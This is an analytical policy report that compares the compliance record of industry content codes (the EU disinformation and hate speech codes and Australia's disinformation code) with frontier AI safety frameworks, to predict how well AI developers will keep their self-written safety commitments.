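# What the record of industry content codes predicts about frontier AI safety frameworks

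## What industry codes and AI safety frameworks are

An industry code is a written set of commitments that companies in one industry sign or adopt, with or without legal backing. Since 2016, technology companies, advertisers and their trade bodies have signed several codes promising to limit hate speech, disinformation, harmful advertising and unsafe material online. A frontier AI safety framework ("framework" for short) is a newer, similar document that sets out a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI at or near the limit of current capabilities.

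Under both industry content codes and frontier AI safety frameworks, companies write many of the rules that bind them. The codes have existed long enough for outsiders to see which promises companies kept, but the frameworks are too new for that. This report compares the frameworks' features with those of codes that failed and codes that worked, to predict what governments and the public should expect.

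### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statute

Regulators usually sort their options by how much the state is involved. *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a range from schemes that industry runs without formal oversight, through schemes with some statutory control, to full statutory intervention.

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, and the state does no more than monitor them. The usual example from online content is the original 2018 version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), it was the first time platforms had agreed on a common set of self-regulatory standards. A signatory (a company or body that has signed a code, sometimes only for part of its commitments) faced no legal penalty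 for breaking it. The code was not purely self-regulatory, however, because the European Commission started it and monitored it.

Under co-regulation, industry writes or helps to write the rules, and a public authority approves, audits or enforces them. One example is UK broadcast advertising, where an industry body handles complaints and Ofcom keeps its legal powers in reserve (Prosser, 2004, *Regulator Publishes Criteria for Promoting Effective Co- and Self-regulation*). Such reserve powers are a legal backstop, meaning that the state can impose or enforce rules if the industry's own rules fail.

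Under statutory regulation, lawmakers or a regulator make the rules and the state enforces them. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections and public debate.

Mündges and Park, using a scheme from the legal scholars Stasi and Parcu, place the three forms on a spectrum, each with a weakness. Statutes are hard to keep current with technology and can serve as cover for censorship. Co-regulation risks capture, in which the regulator comes to share the industry's view. Self-regulation leaves private companies with public power and little accountability. A code can move along the spectrum over time, as the disinformation code did when the EU began to tie it to the Digital Services Act.

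Ofcom also told an inquiry into the British press that self-regulation needs a strong alignment between participants' incentives and the wider public interest (evidence reprinted in the UK Parliament Communications Committee's *Media convergence*). That alignment is weak when a company profits from the conduct its code restricts, so something else has to make the company comply.

### The parts of a code

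Every code on the spectrum has five parts, although drafters sometimes leave one nearly empty. The table illustrates each part in order, using a commitment from the 2022 version of the disinformation code on giving researchers access to platform data.

| Part | What it settles | Researchers' access to data |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When a duty comes into force | A very large platform signs up to the measure, and a report then falls due every six months |
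| Commitment | What the company must do | Share data with vetted researchers and help to fund an independent body that vets them |
| Source of evidence | What shows whether the company did it | The company's own report, with an account of its funding and a count of projects that received data |
| Judge | Who decides whether that is good enough | The Commission and outside researchers could assess the report, but nobody could issue a binding ruling under the code itself |
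| Consequence | What follows a failure | Criticism, and no legal penalty while the code stood alone |

Lawmakers and regulators have separately drawn up similar lists. Article 4a of the EU's audiovisual media directive (*Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*) requires national codes of conduct to have clear objectives, regular and independent monitoring, and effective enforcement with proportionate sanctions. Ofcom's *Criteria for promoting effective co and self-regulation* include credible sanctions, audits against performance indicators and a way to appeal.

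Article 4a has no provision on triggers. The omission does little harm in broadcasting and advertising, because it is clear whether a programme went out, and anyone who saw it can complain. The trigger is often the hardest part in AI, where someone must first establish what a model can do.

### Signing, reporting, conduct and outcome

People who report that a company "complied" with a code may mean different things. The weakest sense is that the company signed it. Reporting compliance means that the company filed what it promised to file, conduct compliance means that it did what it promised to do, and outcome compliance means that the harm the code was meant to reduce went down.

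Suppose a video platform signs a code against fraudulent investment advertisements. It promises to review every user-flagged advertisement within a day of the flag and to publish figures twice a year. It does both, and its reports are complete and on time. But fraudsters open new accounts faster than users can flag the old ones, and customers lose as much money in December as they did in January. The platform has succeeded on reporting and conduct but failed on outcome. If the fraudsters had instead moved to a rival site for unrelated reasons, losses would have fallen even if the platform had done nothing.

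Much of the research on codes measures reporting, because reports are what outsiders can get. Mündges and Park reviewed 859 pages of platform reports and graded whether each answer gave the information the code called for. This careful test of reporting could not show how much disinformation the platforms removed, or whether users saw less of it.

In the sociologists' theory of why reporting and conduct differ, developed by Meyer and Rowan and by Brunsson, some organisations separate the formal structure they display from the work they do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their frameworks, draws on this work. On this account, well-kept policies are weak evidence of conduct, since managers may maintain them precisely because outsiders look at them.

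### Frontier AI safety frameworks

The first framework was the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a non-profit, since renamed METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy was loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous material. Anthropic noted that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, but nobody had yet built the systems that the higher AI levels would cover. It therefore defined the current level and the next one, and promised to define each further level before reaching it.

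Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide in advance that a model needs more protection than its earlier models had if it can give someone with only basic scientific training real help in making biological weapons. Its staff then test for that ability, perhaps by having biologists grade the model's answers, or by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. If the results show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards it named beforehand.

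Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Others limit what users can obtain, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, or restrictions on access. Anthropic also committed in its first policy to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models than it could protect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason for tying the duty to what a model could do rather than to harm it has done. Older high-risk industries improved their safety practice by learning from accidents, but some accidents with advanced AI might be irreversible or global in scale, which would leave little chance to learn from them.

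Governments helped spread the idea. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British ministers asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described what a good policy might contain, including risk thresholds, safeguards that the company decides on in advance, and preparations to pause. It stressed that none of this was mandatory. Officials also proposed a demanding standard for thresholds, under which observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had met one.

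The larger step came at the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that sixteen companies agreed on 21 May 2024 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. Each company promised to publish a framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gives the full text, commits signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. "In the extreme", signatories are not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

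Four more companies joined later, making twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Zhu still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026.

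That leaves eight signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, shows no published framework for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had not kept even their promise to publish, which was the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and the easiest for an outsider to check.

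A typical framework has all five parts of a code. The threshold is the trigger, the safeguards are the commitment, and a pause or a withheld release is the consequence. The evidence comes mostly from the developer's own tests, and the developer is usually also the judge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, criticizes the voluntary commitments mainly because the laboratories define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. The Seoul text did little to change this, since signatories had only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework.

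Developers can also rewrite the rules. Companies revised the EU disinformation code once between 2018 and 2022. METR's *Published company policies* counts nine versions of Anthropic's policy by 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it makes it harder to tell what a company had promised at a given time.

AI safety frameworks began as self-regulation, with governments as hosts and witnesses, but have since moved towards co-regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and California have both attached legal duties to frameworks, and that California's law has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

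### Reasoning from past cases

Nobody can yet answer the question by studying the frameworks alone. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. Some of this may improve with time, but time will not make vague commitments clearer. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments vague, which makes it difficult for an outsider to determine whether a company kept them.

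The alternative is to argue from past cases. If codes with a certain feature, such as companies assessing themselves, mostly turned out a certain way, then frameworks, which share that feature, will probably turn out the same way. This argument can be weak because the feature may have accompanied the result without causing it, and because codes and frameworks may differ in a way that matters more than the feature they share. Researchers have also studied only a modest number of codes closely.

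The choice of past cases is also open to dispute. When Anthropic announced its policy, it compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. Stelling and colleagues drew their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries are a sensible source of standards but a poorer guide to what developers will do, because a public authority certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, while the developers who wrote the first frameworks answered to no such authority. In that respect, the frameworks are more like the content codes. Google, Meta and Microsoft also signed both the disinformation code and the Seoul commitments.

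Whether AI safety frameworks work depends largely on whether incentives align in the way Ofcom thought self-regulation needs. Anthropic argued that they could, because a developer that must pause until its safeguards are ready has a strong reason to build them, and if its rivals adopt the same rule, they may compete to be safer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues the opposite, that safety costs money and that when one laboratory relaxes its standards, the others come under pressure to follow. The content codes can help answer this question because they show what companies did when a promise became expensive to keep.

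The codes are a weaker guide on two other matters, how visible lapses are and what kind of harm they cause. Posts and advertisements are public, so a researcher can collect a thousand of them and count the violations, whereas a model in training sits inside the company. Frameworks may therefore do worse than the codes, because lapses are harder to see. Hateful posts appear every day, while Anthropic's first policy concerned events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is less clear whether this difference will make frameworks do better or worse. A company has far more to lose from one such event than from a bad month of moderation, but it could go for years without any sign that its safeguards were too weak.

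## Disinformation codes: companies report on themselves

Disinformation codes resemble AI safety frameworks most closely in that outsiders judge companies by what the companies report about themselves. The EU has had such a code since 2018 and Australia since 2021, long enough for researchers and a regulator to read several rounds of reports and assess what outsiders can learn from them.

### What changed between 2018 and 2022

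The European Commission, national media regulators and academics all reviewed how the 2018 code was working and, according to Mündges and Park, made similar criticisms. Some commitments were vague, and the code did not cover enough. It also lacked measurable objectives, key performance indicators (figures by which a company agrees in advance to be judged) and independent checks on companies' claims.

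These faults make each other worse. If a platform promises to improve its policies against fake accounts without giving a number or a date, it can report almost any change as progress. A reviewer who doubts the report has no target to compare it with and no access to the company's records. Even so, CovidCheck, a 2021 review of the code during the pandemic, found differences between what platforms said they were doing and what they did.

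The 2022 version was far more detailed, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures. Six of its nine sections cover advertising that funds disinformation, political advertising, manipulation such as networks of fake accounts, and support for users, researchers and fact-checkers. The other three cover monitoring of the code itself.

For most measures, the code lists what the company must submit. A "qualitative reporting element" is a written answer, such as an account of how the company carries out a policy. A "service level indicator" is a number, often reported separately for each EU country. Representatives of the national media regulators developed a common template in consultation with the signatories so that readers could compare companies' answers.

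### One promise, followed to the report

Commitment 27, the promise to share data with vetted researchers, has four measures. The company helps set up an independent vetting body, helps pay for it, shares personal data with researchers the body approves, and runs pilot projects in the meantime. The company must report on each measure in writing, and for data sharing it must also give the number of projects.

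Honest answers to these questions would be informative, but the code sets no minimum number of projects, and the company supplies every figure. A company could report one meeting, a small payment and no projects, and its report would still be complete.

Most companies did even less. In the first reports, from early 2023, Mündges and Park found that the section on researchers was the weakest of the six. Written information was missing or incomplete for 83% of the relevant measures, and data for 89%. Google, for example, listed only Google Trends, which shows what people search for, as a public source of real-time data on YouTube. Data on which videos YouTube had flagged, removed or recommended would be more useful to a researcher studying disinformation.

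The results for the first half of 2024 were little better. Botan and Meyer (2025) assessed the companies' reports in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, written for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. They graded Google, Meta and Microsoft "low" and TikTok "partial" on Commitment 27. Meta mentioned two pilot projects but published nothing substantial about their structure, scope or results. One of the experts the Observatory surveyed had taken part in a data-sharing pilot, using Meta's data on the EU elections, and rated it good.

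### How complete the reports were

Mündges and Park graded 859 pages of first-round reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X). For each measure in the six substantive sections, coders recorded whether the written answer lacked anything the code required, and whether figures were missing or came from an unsuitable method. They then graded each response overall as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). An "adequate" answer showed some effort but might lack important details or evidence. Two people coded each section independently, and the lead authors settled their disagreements.

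| Company | Measures with gaps in the written answer | Measures with gaps in the data | Average grade (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

The percentages count every measure with something missing, so they include nearly complete answers as well as blank ones. Without Twitter, the average grade rises only to 2.0, so Twitter alone does not explain the result.

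Many of the gaps arose because companies answered a different question from the one they were asked. Under the code, companies were supposed to report what tools they offered to improve users' media literacy, but Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. When asked about its labels on fact-checked posts, Meta wrote "we know this program is working" but gave little evidence.

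The numbers also had problems. The template listed twelve manipulative techniques, such as buying fake followers, and Microsoft gave data on four. For fake followers, it counted the fake accounts that had followed someone on LinkedIn, so an account that followed hundreds of people counted once. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta put the share on its own platforms at around 5%. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low. The companies may also have counted different things, as often happens when each chooses its own method.

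Twitter's report had many empty sections, and much of the rest seemed to be copied from its website. Twitter left the code in May 2023, a few months after filing the report. The gaps turned out to be a useful warning, and outsiders could see them without access to the company.

The section on political advertising received the best grade, 2.2, with no gaps in the data, but companies could do well in it partly because they had little to report. Three of the five had opted out of most of its measures, saying they banned political advertisements. Mündges and Park did not test these bans, and earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

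The grades also involve judgement, and they cover the companies' first attempt at a long new template, so the companies might have improved with practice. The Observatory's assessment is the best later evidence, but it used a different scale and covered only eight commitments, so the two sets of grades cannot be read as a trend.

For that assessment, two reviewers examined each service and compared its claims with outside sources where they could. They gave 32 grades, one for each of the four companies on each of the eight commitments. Twelve were "low", and Microsoft received eight of those, though Botan and Meyer caution that Bing and LinkedIn have their own risk profile. At most four were "high", but the exact number is uncertain because the assessment rates TikTok's media literacy work "high" in one place and "partial" in another. The rest were "partial", typically because a company described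 a programme without showing how many people used it or what it achieved.

The Observatory also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how useful the companies' efforts were, and their answers did not always match the grades for reporting. TikTok earned a "high" for its reports on data access because it published its application process and the number of applications from each country, but the experts rated the access itself poor. One researcher said the data from TikTok's research tool did not match what they had collected directly from the site. Meta's reports on the same commitment earned only a "partial", but the experts rated its data access excellent. These ratings are based on only 17 mentions of Meta's tools and two of TikTok's, but they are still a reason to doubt that the company with the best reports is doing the most.

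Botan and Meyer concluded that without stronger enforcement the code risked remaining "performative rather than impactful". In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the code gained legal status under the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), these cover July to December 2025 and have separate chapters on elections and on crises such as the war in Ukraine. The companies still write the reports, but independent auditors must now check each year whether signatories keep their commitments.

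### Australia: a regulator without the data

Australia's code is more clearly self-regulation. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a trade association for technology companies, developed it at the government's request and administers it. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's media regulator, oversees the code and reports on it to the government, but cannot force a company to hand over information or keep its commitments. Under DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021), companies accept some minimum commitments and choose which others to adopt. They report once a year, and DIGI appoints an independent reviewer to comment on the reports.

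ACMA has mainly asked whether the companies' efforts have any effect. In a submission on the code, ACMA (2022) said that signatories needed to explain more clearly how their measures were reducing harm, and to name the indicators they used to track progress. The signatories did not do so. In its second report to the government, ACMA (2023) found that reporting would have to improve before anyone could assess progress towards the code's objectives. InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'* quotes the regulator as saying that without robust administration of the code it was "impossible to assess" whether the companies' actions were achieving the intended outcomes. Two years after the code began, users still could not find out which of the code's outcomes each company had signed up to.

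For its third report, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), ACMA reviewed every set of company reports since 2021 and tried to build consistent data series from them. It found that TikTok had committed to all eleven outcomes in the code but identified no Australian figures for six of them. Meta reported removing 180,000 pieces of content from Australian accounts in 2021, and later described the same number as a global total. TikTok labelled some figures as Australian that were most likely global. Microsoft's total for complaints did not match its own breakdown. ACMA did not accuse anyone of trying to mislead, and blamed the reporting system more than individual mistakes. But ACMA found these errors only by comparing one year's report with another's, which most readers would not have done.

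ACMA had also started to design a common set of measurements, and hired a consultancy, Moonshot, to check the design. Moonshot concluded that it was "essentially infeasible" for third parties to verify the companies' data or collect their own. The new measurements would therefore depend on honest and careful reporting by the companies, much like the old ones. Outsiders have had more success testing how platforms respond to complaints, as they did under the EU's hate speech code, but those tests do not measure how much disinformation a platform carries.

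After two stabbing attacks in Sydney in April 2024, false claims about the attackers spread online, and ACMA asked platforms directly what they had done in response. Most replied promptly, but some left out the information ACMA had requested about whether their systems worked. X met with ACMA but, as of the third report, had not supplied any information.

X had been outside the code since November 2023, when an independent committee withdrew X's signatory status because the company had, for an extended period, given the public no way to report breaches of its policies. This was the heaviest penalty available to the committee. As ACMA pointed out, expelling X also ended its annual reports, so the public learned less about the company that had behaved worst.

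ACMA's *Fourth report on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation* (2025) covers the companies' activity in 2024 and came with a count of every dataset in their reports. Of the 170 datasets, 117 were specific to Australia, which ACMA called a modest improvement for most signatories. But only 27 of the Australian datasets went back three years or more, according to ACMA's summary of the report, and 25 of those came from Microsoft. Google, Meta and TikTok had none, so readers of their reports could rarely tell whether things were getting better.

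Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code* reports that the regulator was still asking for standard metrics and comparable figures in its fifth report. By then the code had seven signatories. After a bill to give ACMA enforcement powers collapsed, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted that the code was Australia's only instrument against misinformation. The signatories' ambitions may be shrinking. DIGI opened a review of the code in 2025, and UTS (2025) reported that the review's main question was whether to drop misinformation and cover only falsehoods that people spread deliberately.

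### The case for the codes

The codes gave outsiders more information about the companies, and so more to criticise. The EU code's template allowed them to compare five companies on the same measures and show that some had answered a question that others said they could not. In Australia, by ACMA's count, Google added 23 Australian data points for 2023, including spending on political advertisements during that year's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, and TikTok added 12.

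The companies also point to cooperation and new tools. DIGI (2025) highlighted efforts to show users when content is AI-generated, and said the next review of the code would consider ACMA's recommendations on reporting, governance and complaints. In Europe, 17 of the fact-checkers and other experts who answered the Observatory's survey had agreements with Meta, and on average rated the experience good. Botan and Meyer also credit Google with testing its fact-checking panels in experiments and paying into a fund that supports fact-checkers and researchers.

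The European Commission also argues that the code is now a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether large platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. On this view, the voluntary years were useful because companies and regulators worked out what to report before reporting had legal consequences.

These are real gains, though it is hard to say how many the codes caused. A company can report programmes it would have run anyway, and it can withdraw them. In early 2025, during the Observatory's survey, Meta's chief executive announced changes to the company's US fact-checking partnerships. Later that year, ACMA found that support for fact-checking in Australia appeared to be stalling.

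### Why counting removals does not measure harm

Most of the numbers in these reports describe activity: posts removed, labels applied, accounts banned. A measure of impact would describe the harm itself, such as how many people saw a false claim about a vaccine or how much money the people behind it made. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, objects that the EU code never defined success in terms of impact. It points out that stopping ten harmful incidents is an excellent result if only ten were going to happen, but a poor one if a hundred were.

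The number of posts a platform removes equals the number that break the rules multiplied by the share it catches. If 10,000 posts break the rules in one year and the platform catches one in ten, it removes 1,000 and leaves 9,000 online. If 40,000 break the rules the next year and it catches one in forty, it again removes 1,000 but leaves 39,000 online. A report that gives only removals would show no change. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes how many dangerous requests its filters blocked, readers also need to know how many got through.

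A company can also change the count by changing its rules or categories. The following figures, compiled by ACMA from the companies' reports, show how many pieces of misinformation were removed in Australia.

| Platform | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91,000 | 9,700 | 350 |
| TikTok | 15,702 | 28,511 | 20,954 |
| YouTube | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,169 |
| LinkedIn | 5,602 | 1,540 | 1,259 |

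Meta's removals fell by more than 99% in two years. Meta attributed the fall in 2023 to changes in its rules on COVID-19, and ACMA suspected that Meta's figures covered only health misinformation. The fall therefore doesn't show that misinformation had nearly vanished from Facebook and Instagram, or that Meta had stopped trying to remove it. YouTube's figure rose tenfold in 2023 because Google combined misinformation with spam and scams in a single number that year. Google did not say why it combined them.

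Meta put warning labels on about 9 million pieces of content on Facebook in Australia in 2022 and 9.2 million in 2023, while its removals fell by almost 90%. A reader could cite the removals to argue that Meta was doing less, or the labels to argue that it was keeping up, but neither figure shows how much misinformation Australians saw.

Some measures at least show a change in what people do. TikTok, for example, has published how often users decide not to share a video after seeing a warning on it. Surveys don't rely on the companies' data. ACMA (2025) found that 23% of Australian adults had reported their latest encounter with misinformation to the platform. Of those who knew the outcome, 30% had been told that the content broke no rules, down from 52% a year earlier. The drop may mean that platforms have become more willing to act, or that users have become better at identifying content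 that breaks the rules. Such surveys also miss the most important cases, in which people believe the false claim and so don't report it.

The EU code did include a plan to measure impact. Its signatories promised "structural indicators" that would show whether disinformation was spreading less, on each platform and across the EU. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the working group missed the deadline. It had only a pilot study by the company TrustLab, covering six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. TrustLab searched for keywords linked to disinformation and calculated what share of the results was false or misleading. This allowed comparisons between platforms, but, as Mündges and Park observe, people mostly come across content in personalised feeds. To measure what appears there, researchers would need the platforms' own records of what they showed users.

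## The EU hate speech code: outsiders test the companies

Companies promised less under the EU's hate speech code than under its disinformation code, but outsiders could check more of what they promised. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the three-page code with the European Commission in May 2016. They committed mainly to reviewing most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and removing the posts where necessary. A notice is a report from a user or an organisation that a post breaks the law. Eight more services, including Instagram and TikTok, had joined by mid-2022.

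Anyone with an account can report a post and then check whether it is still up. Independent testers can therefore create test cases and record how the company responds.

### How the test works

The Commission ran the test seven times between 2016 and 2022, for about six weeks each time. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the procedure, drawing on interviews and on two surveys of the groups that took part. Staff at these groups, mostly anti-racism and LGBT organisations, looked for posts they considered illegal under their own country's hate speech law. They reported each post with the tools any user has, and recorded whether and when the company removed it and whether it replied.

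If the company ignores the notice, some groups report the post again as "trusted flaggers", expert organisations to which platforms give a direct channel to moderators. The groups then send their records to the Commission, which publishes results for each company by name.

Removals and answers are easy to observe, but companies conduct the reviews internally. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of the groups, pointed out in a report on a 2019 test that outsiders cannot see when a review takes place. INACH therefore recorded when the company acted or replied instead.

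The official review figures are hard to reconcile with this. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021), YouTube reviewed 88.8% of notices within 24 hours, but it removed only 58.8% of the posts and answered 7.3% of the notices, so testers could have seen a removal or an answer for at most 66% of notices. The review figure must either leave out many notices that got no visible response or include information from the company. The IHRA, an intergovernmental body for Holocaust remembrance, described the 2016 figure as a share "of all responses", which suggests that notices without a response were left out. If so, the official figures overstate how quickly companies dealt with notices, and the removal rate is a more reliable measure.

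### The results

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) covers 600 notices sent by twelve organisations in nine countries. The Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) covers 3,634 notices sent by 36 organisations in 21 countries.

| Test held | Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
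| October–November 2016 | December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| March–May 2017 | June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| November–December 2018 | January 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| November–December 2019 | June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March–April 2021 | October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March–May 2022 | November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

At the 2022 rates, companies that received 1,000 notices would have reviewed 644 of them within 24 hours, 127 more within 48 hours, 215 within a week and 14 later. They would have removed 636 posts and left 364 online, and they would not have answered 336 of the notices. The averages do not show how far these groups overlap, so the number of posts both reviewed within a day and removed could be anywhere from 280 to 636.

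About 76% of the posts were reported through ordinary channels and 24% through trusted flagger channels. The Commission reported that the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for trusted flagger channels, which implies rates of about 83% for those and 58% for ordinary channels. Removal rates differed even more between platforms. YouTube removed 90.4% of the posts reported to it, and Twitter removed 45.4%.

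Even in 2022, every company kept its promise to review a majority of notices within a day. Twitter, the slowest, reviewed 54.3% in that time. Because the promise covered only a majority, the average share reviewed within a day could fall by 26 points in two rounds without any company breaking it. The code set no target for removals.

### Why the figures rose

One possible explanation for the rise in removals is German law. The Network Enforcement Act, passed in June 2017, threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they mishandled complaints about illegal posts. But the removal rate had already risen from 28% to 59% by the second test, which ended in early May. Fortune's *Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube Escalate Hate Speech Removal Under Pressure* (2017), a Reuters report from before the vote, attributed the improvement to pressure from the EU. Companies may have acted in anticipation of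 the law, since the bill was public that spring. However, they were already removing 52% of the posts reported from Germany in 2016, against 11.4% in Austria and 3.6% in Italy, so most of the room for improvement was in other countries.

The law is a more likely explanation for the later gain in speed. The third edition of the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* reports that the rate of review within 24 hours rose from 51% to over 81%. The law came into force between the two tests.

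Publicity probably helped too, because the Commission named each company and journalists reported the scores. But it didn't work on Twitter, which came last among the large platforms in most rounds and whose removal rate was 45.7% in late 2017 and 45.4% in 2022. The Commission also threatened to legislate while it was developing the code, as Bukovská (2019) notes in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*. In 2019, according to Agence Europe, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, was still warning companies to play fair or "face regulatory actions on many fronts".

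Companies and testers also became more familiar with each other. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) records that YouTube went from 10 trusted flagger organisations working on hate speech to 46, and Facebook from 9 to 51. Facebook and Instagram held 51 training sessions on their rules. Groups that know a platform's rules will send notices that its moderators are more likely to accept, which raises the score even if ordinary users get no better treatment. But companies also hired many more moderators in these years, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Political pressure, backed by a credible threat of legislation, best explains the timing, though the size of the first jump is uncertain because the early tests used such different samples.

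### Why the figures fell

The removal rate fell 8.5 points from its peak to 2021, but without Lithuania it would have fallen less than 4 points, from about 64% to 60.5%. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020), which reports the peak, shows that a single Lithuanian LGBT organisation sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices and that companies removed 94.1% of the posts reported from Lithuania. The same organisation sent only 260 notices in 2021.

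A change in the sample explains the loss of speed less easily, because individual platforms also slowed down. Facebook reviewed 95.7% of notices within a day in late 2019, 81.5% in 2021 and 63.8% in 2022. The pandemic is a plausible cause of the first drop, and some of the groups Michalon studied thought it had distracted platforms from hate speech. It explains the second, larger drop in spring 2022 less well. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot explain that drop, because he did not complete the purchase until October 2022.

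When the European Commission published the 2022 results, two commissioners urged companies to commit enough resources (*EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech*, 2022). Their statements suggest that they suspected underinvestment, but the Commission gave no staffing figures to support this. Companies may also have cared less about a voluntary test once binding EU rules were on the way.

Greater respect for free speech probably doesn't explain the fall in removals. Between late 2019 and 2022, the removal rate for posts calling for murder or violence fell from 83.5% to 69.6%, while the rate for defamatory words and pictures rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.1%. If moderators had become more cautious about removing speech, we would expect them to have spared the milder posts first.

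### Whether companies knew they were being tested

The Commission gave companies a broad timeframe for the test but not the exact dates. An official defended this to Michalon on grounds of transparency. Several groups said that companies could also spot the unusual pattern of notices, and one participant said that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the test. The official accepted that companies probably knew when they were being tested, but denied that it changed how they behaved.

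The groups checked this by running unannounced "shadow" tests. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) describes one that began five days after the official test ended. Five organisations sent 658 notices, and the report compares the results with the official results from the same countries.

| Measure | Official test, 2021 | Shadow test, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed within 24 hours | 88.1% | 75.6% |
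| Sender received an answer | 64.1% | 45.7% |
| Post removed | 62.8% | 60.5% |

Companies were slower and answered less often when they had no warning of a test, but they removed almost the same share of posts. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) again found similar removal rates on most platforms, and Instagram was faster than in the official test. YouTube was the exception, removing 36.8% of posts compared with 91.9% in the official test, though the 36.8% figure is probably based on only about twenty notices.

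Larger tests later made YouTube's official score look more doubtful. The Commission called off its own tests in 2023 and 2024, so INACH and its partners ran theirs instead, with around 2,000 cases each year. *Monitoring Report 2023* (INACH, 2023) found that YouTube removed 12% of the posts reported through ordinary channels, and *Monitoring Report 2024* (Berecz and Hofacker, 2024) found that it removed 10.2%. In 2024 every platform removed less than half of the posts reported this way, whereas the official 2022 results imply a rate of about 58%. Changes in company policy or in the groups and countries taking part may explain some of the difference. It is still large enough that the official scores are better read as a measure of what companies could do when they expected a test than of their normal service.

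### Whether removal is the right measure

The testers send notices only about posts they believe to be illegal. A company that deleted every reported post would therefore score 100%, and the test would not detect the lawful posts it had deleted. To measure those deletions, testers would also have to report some lawful but offensive posts and count how many the company removed.

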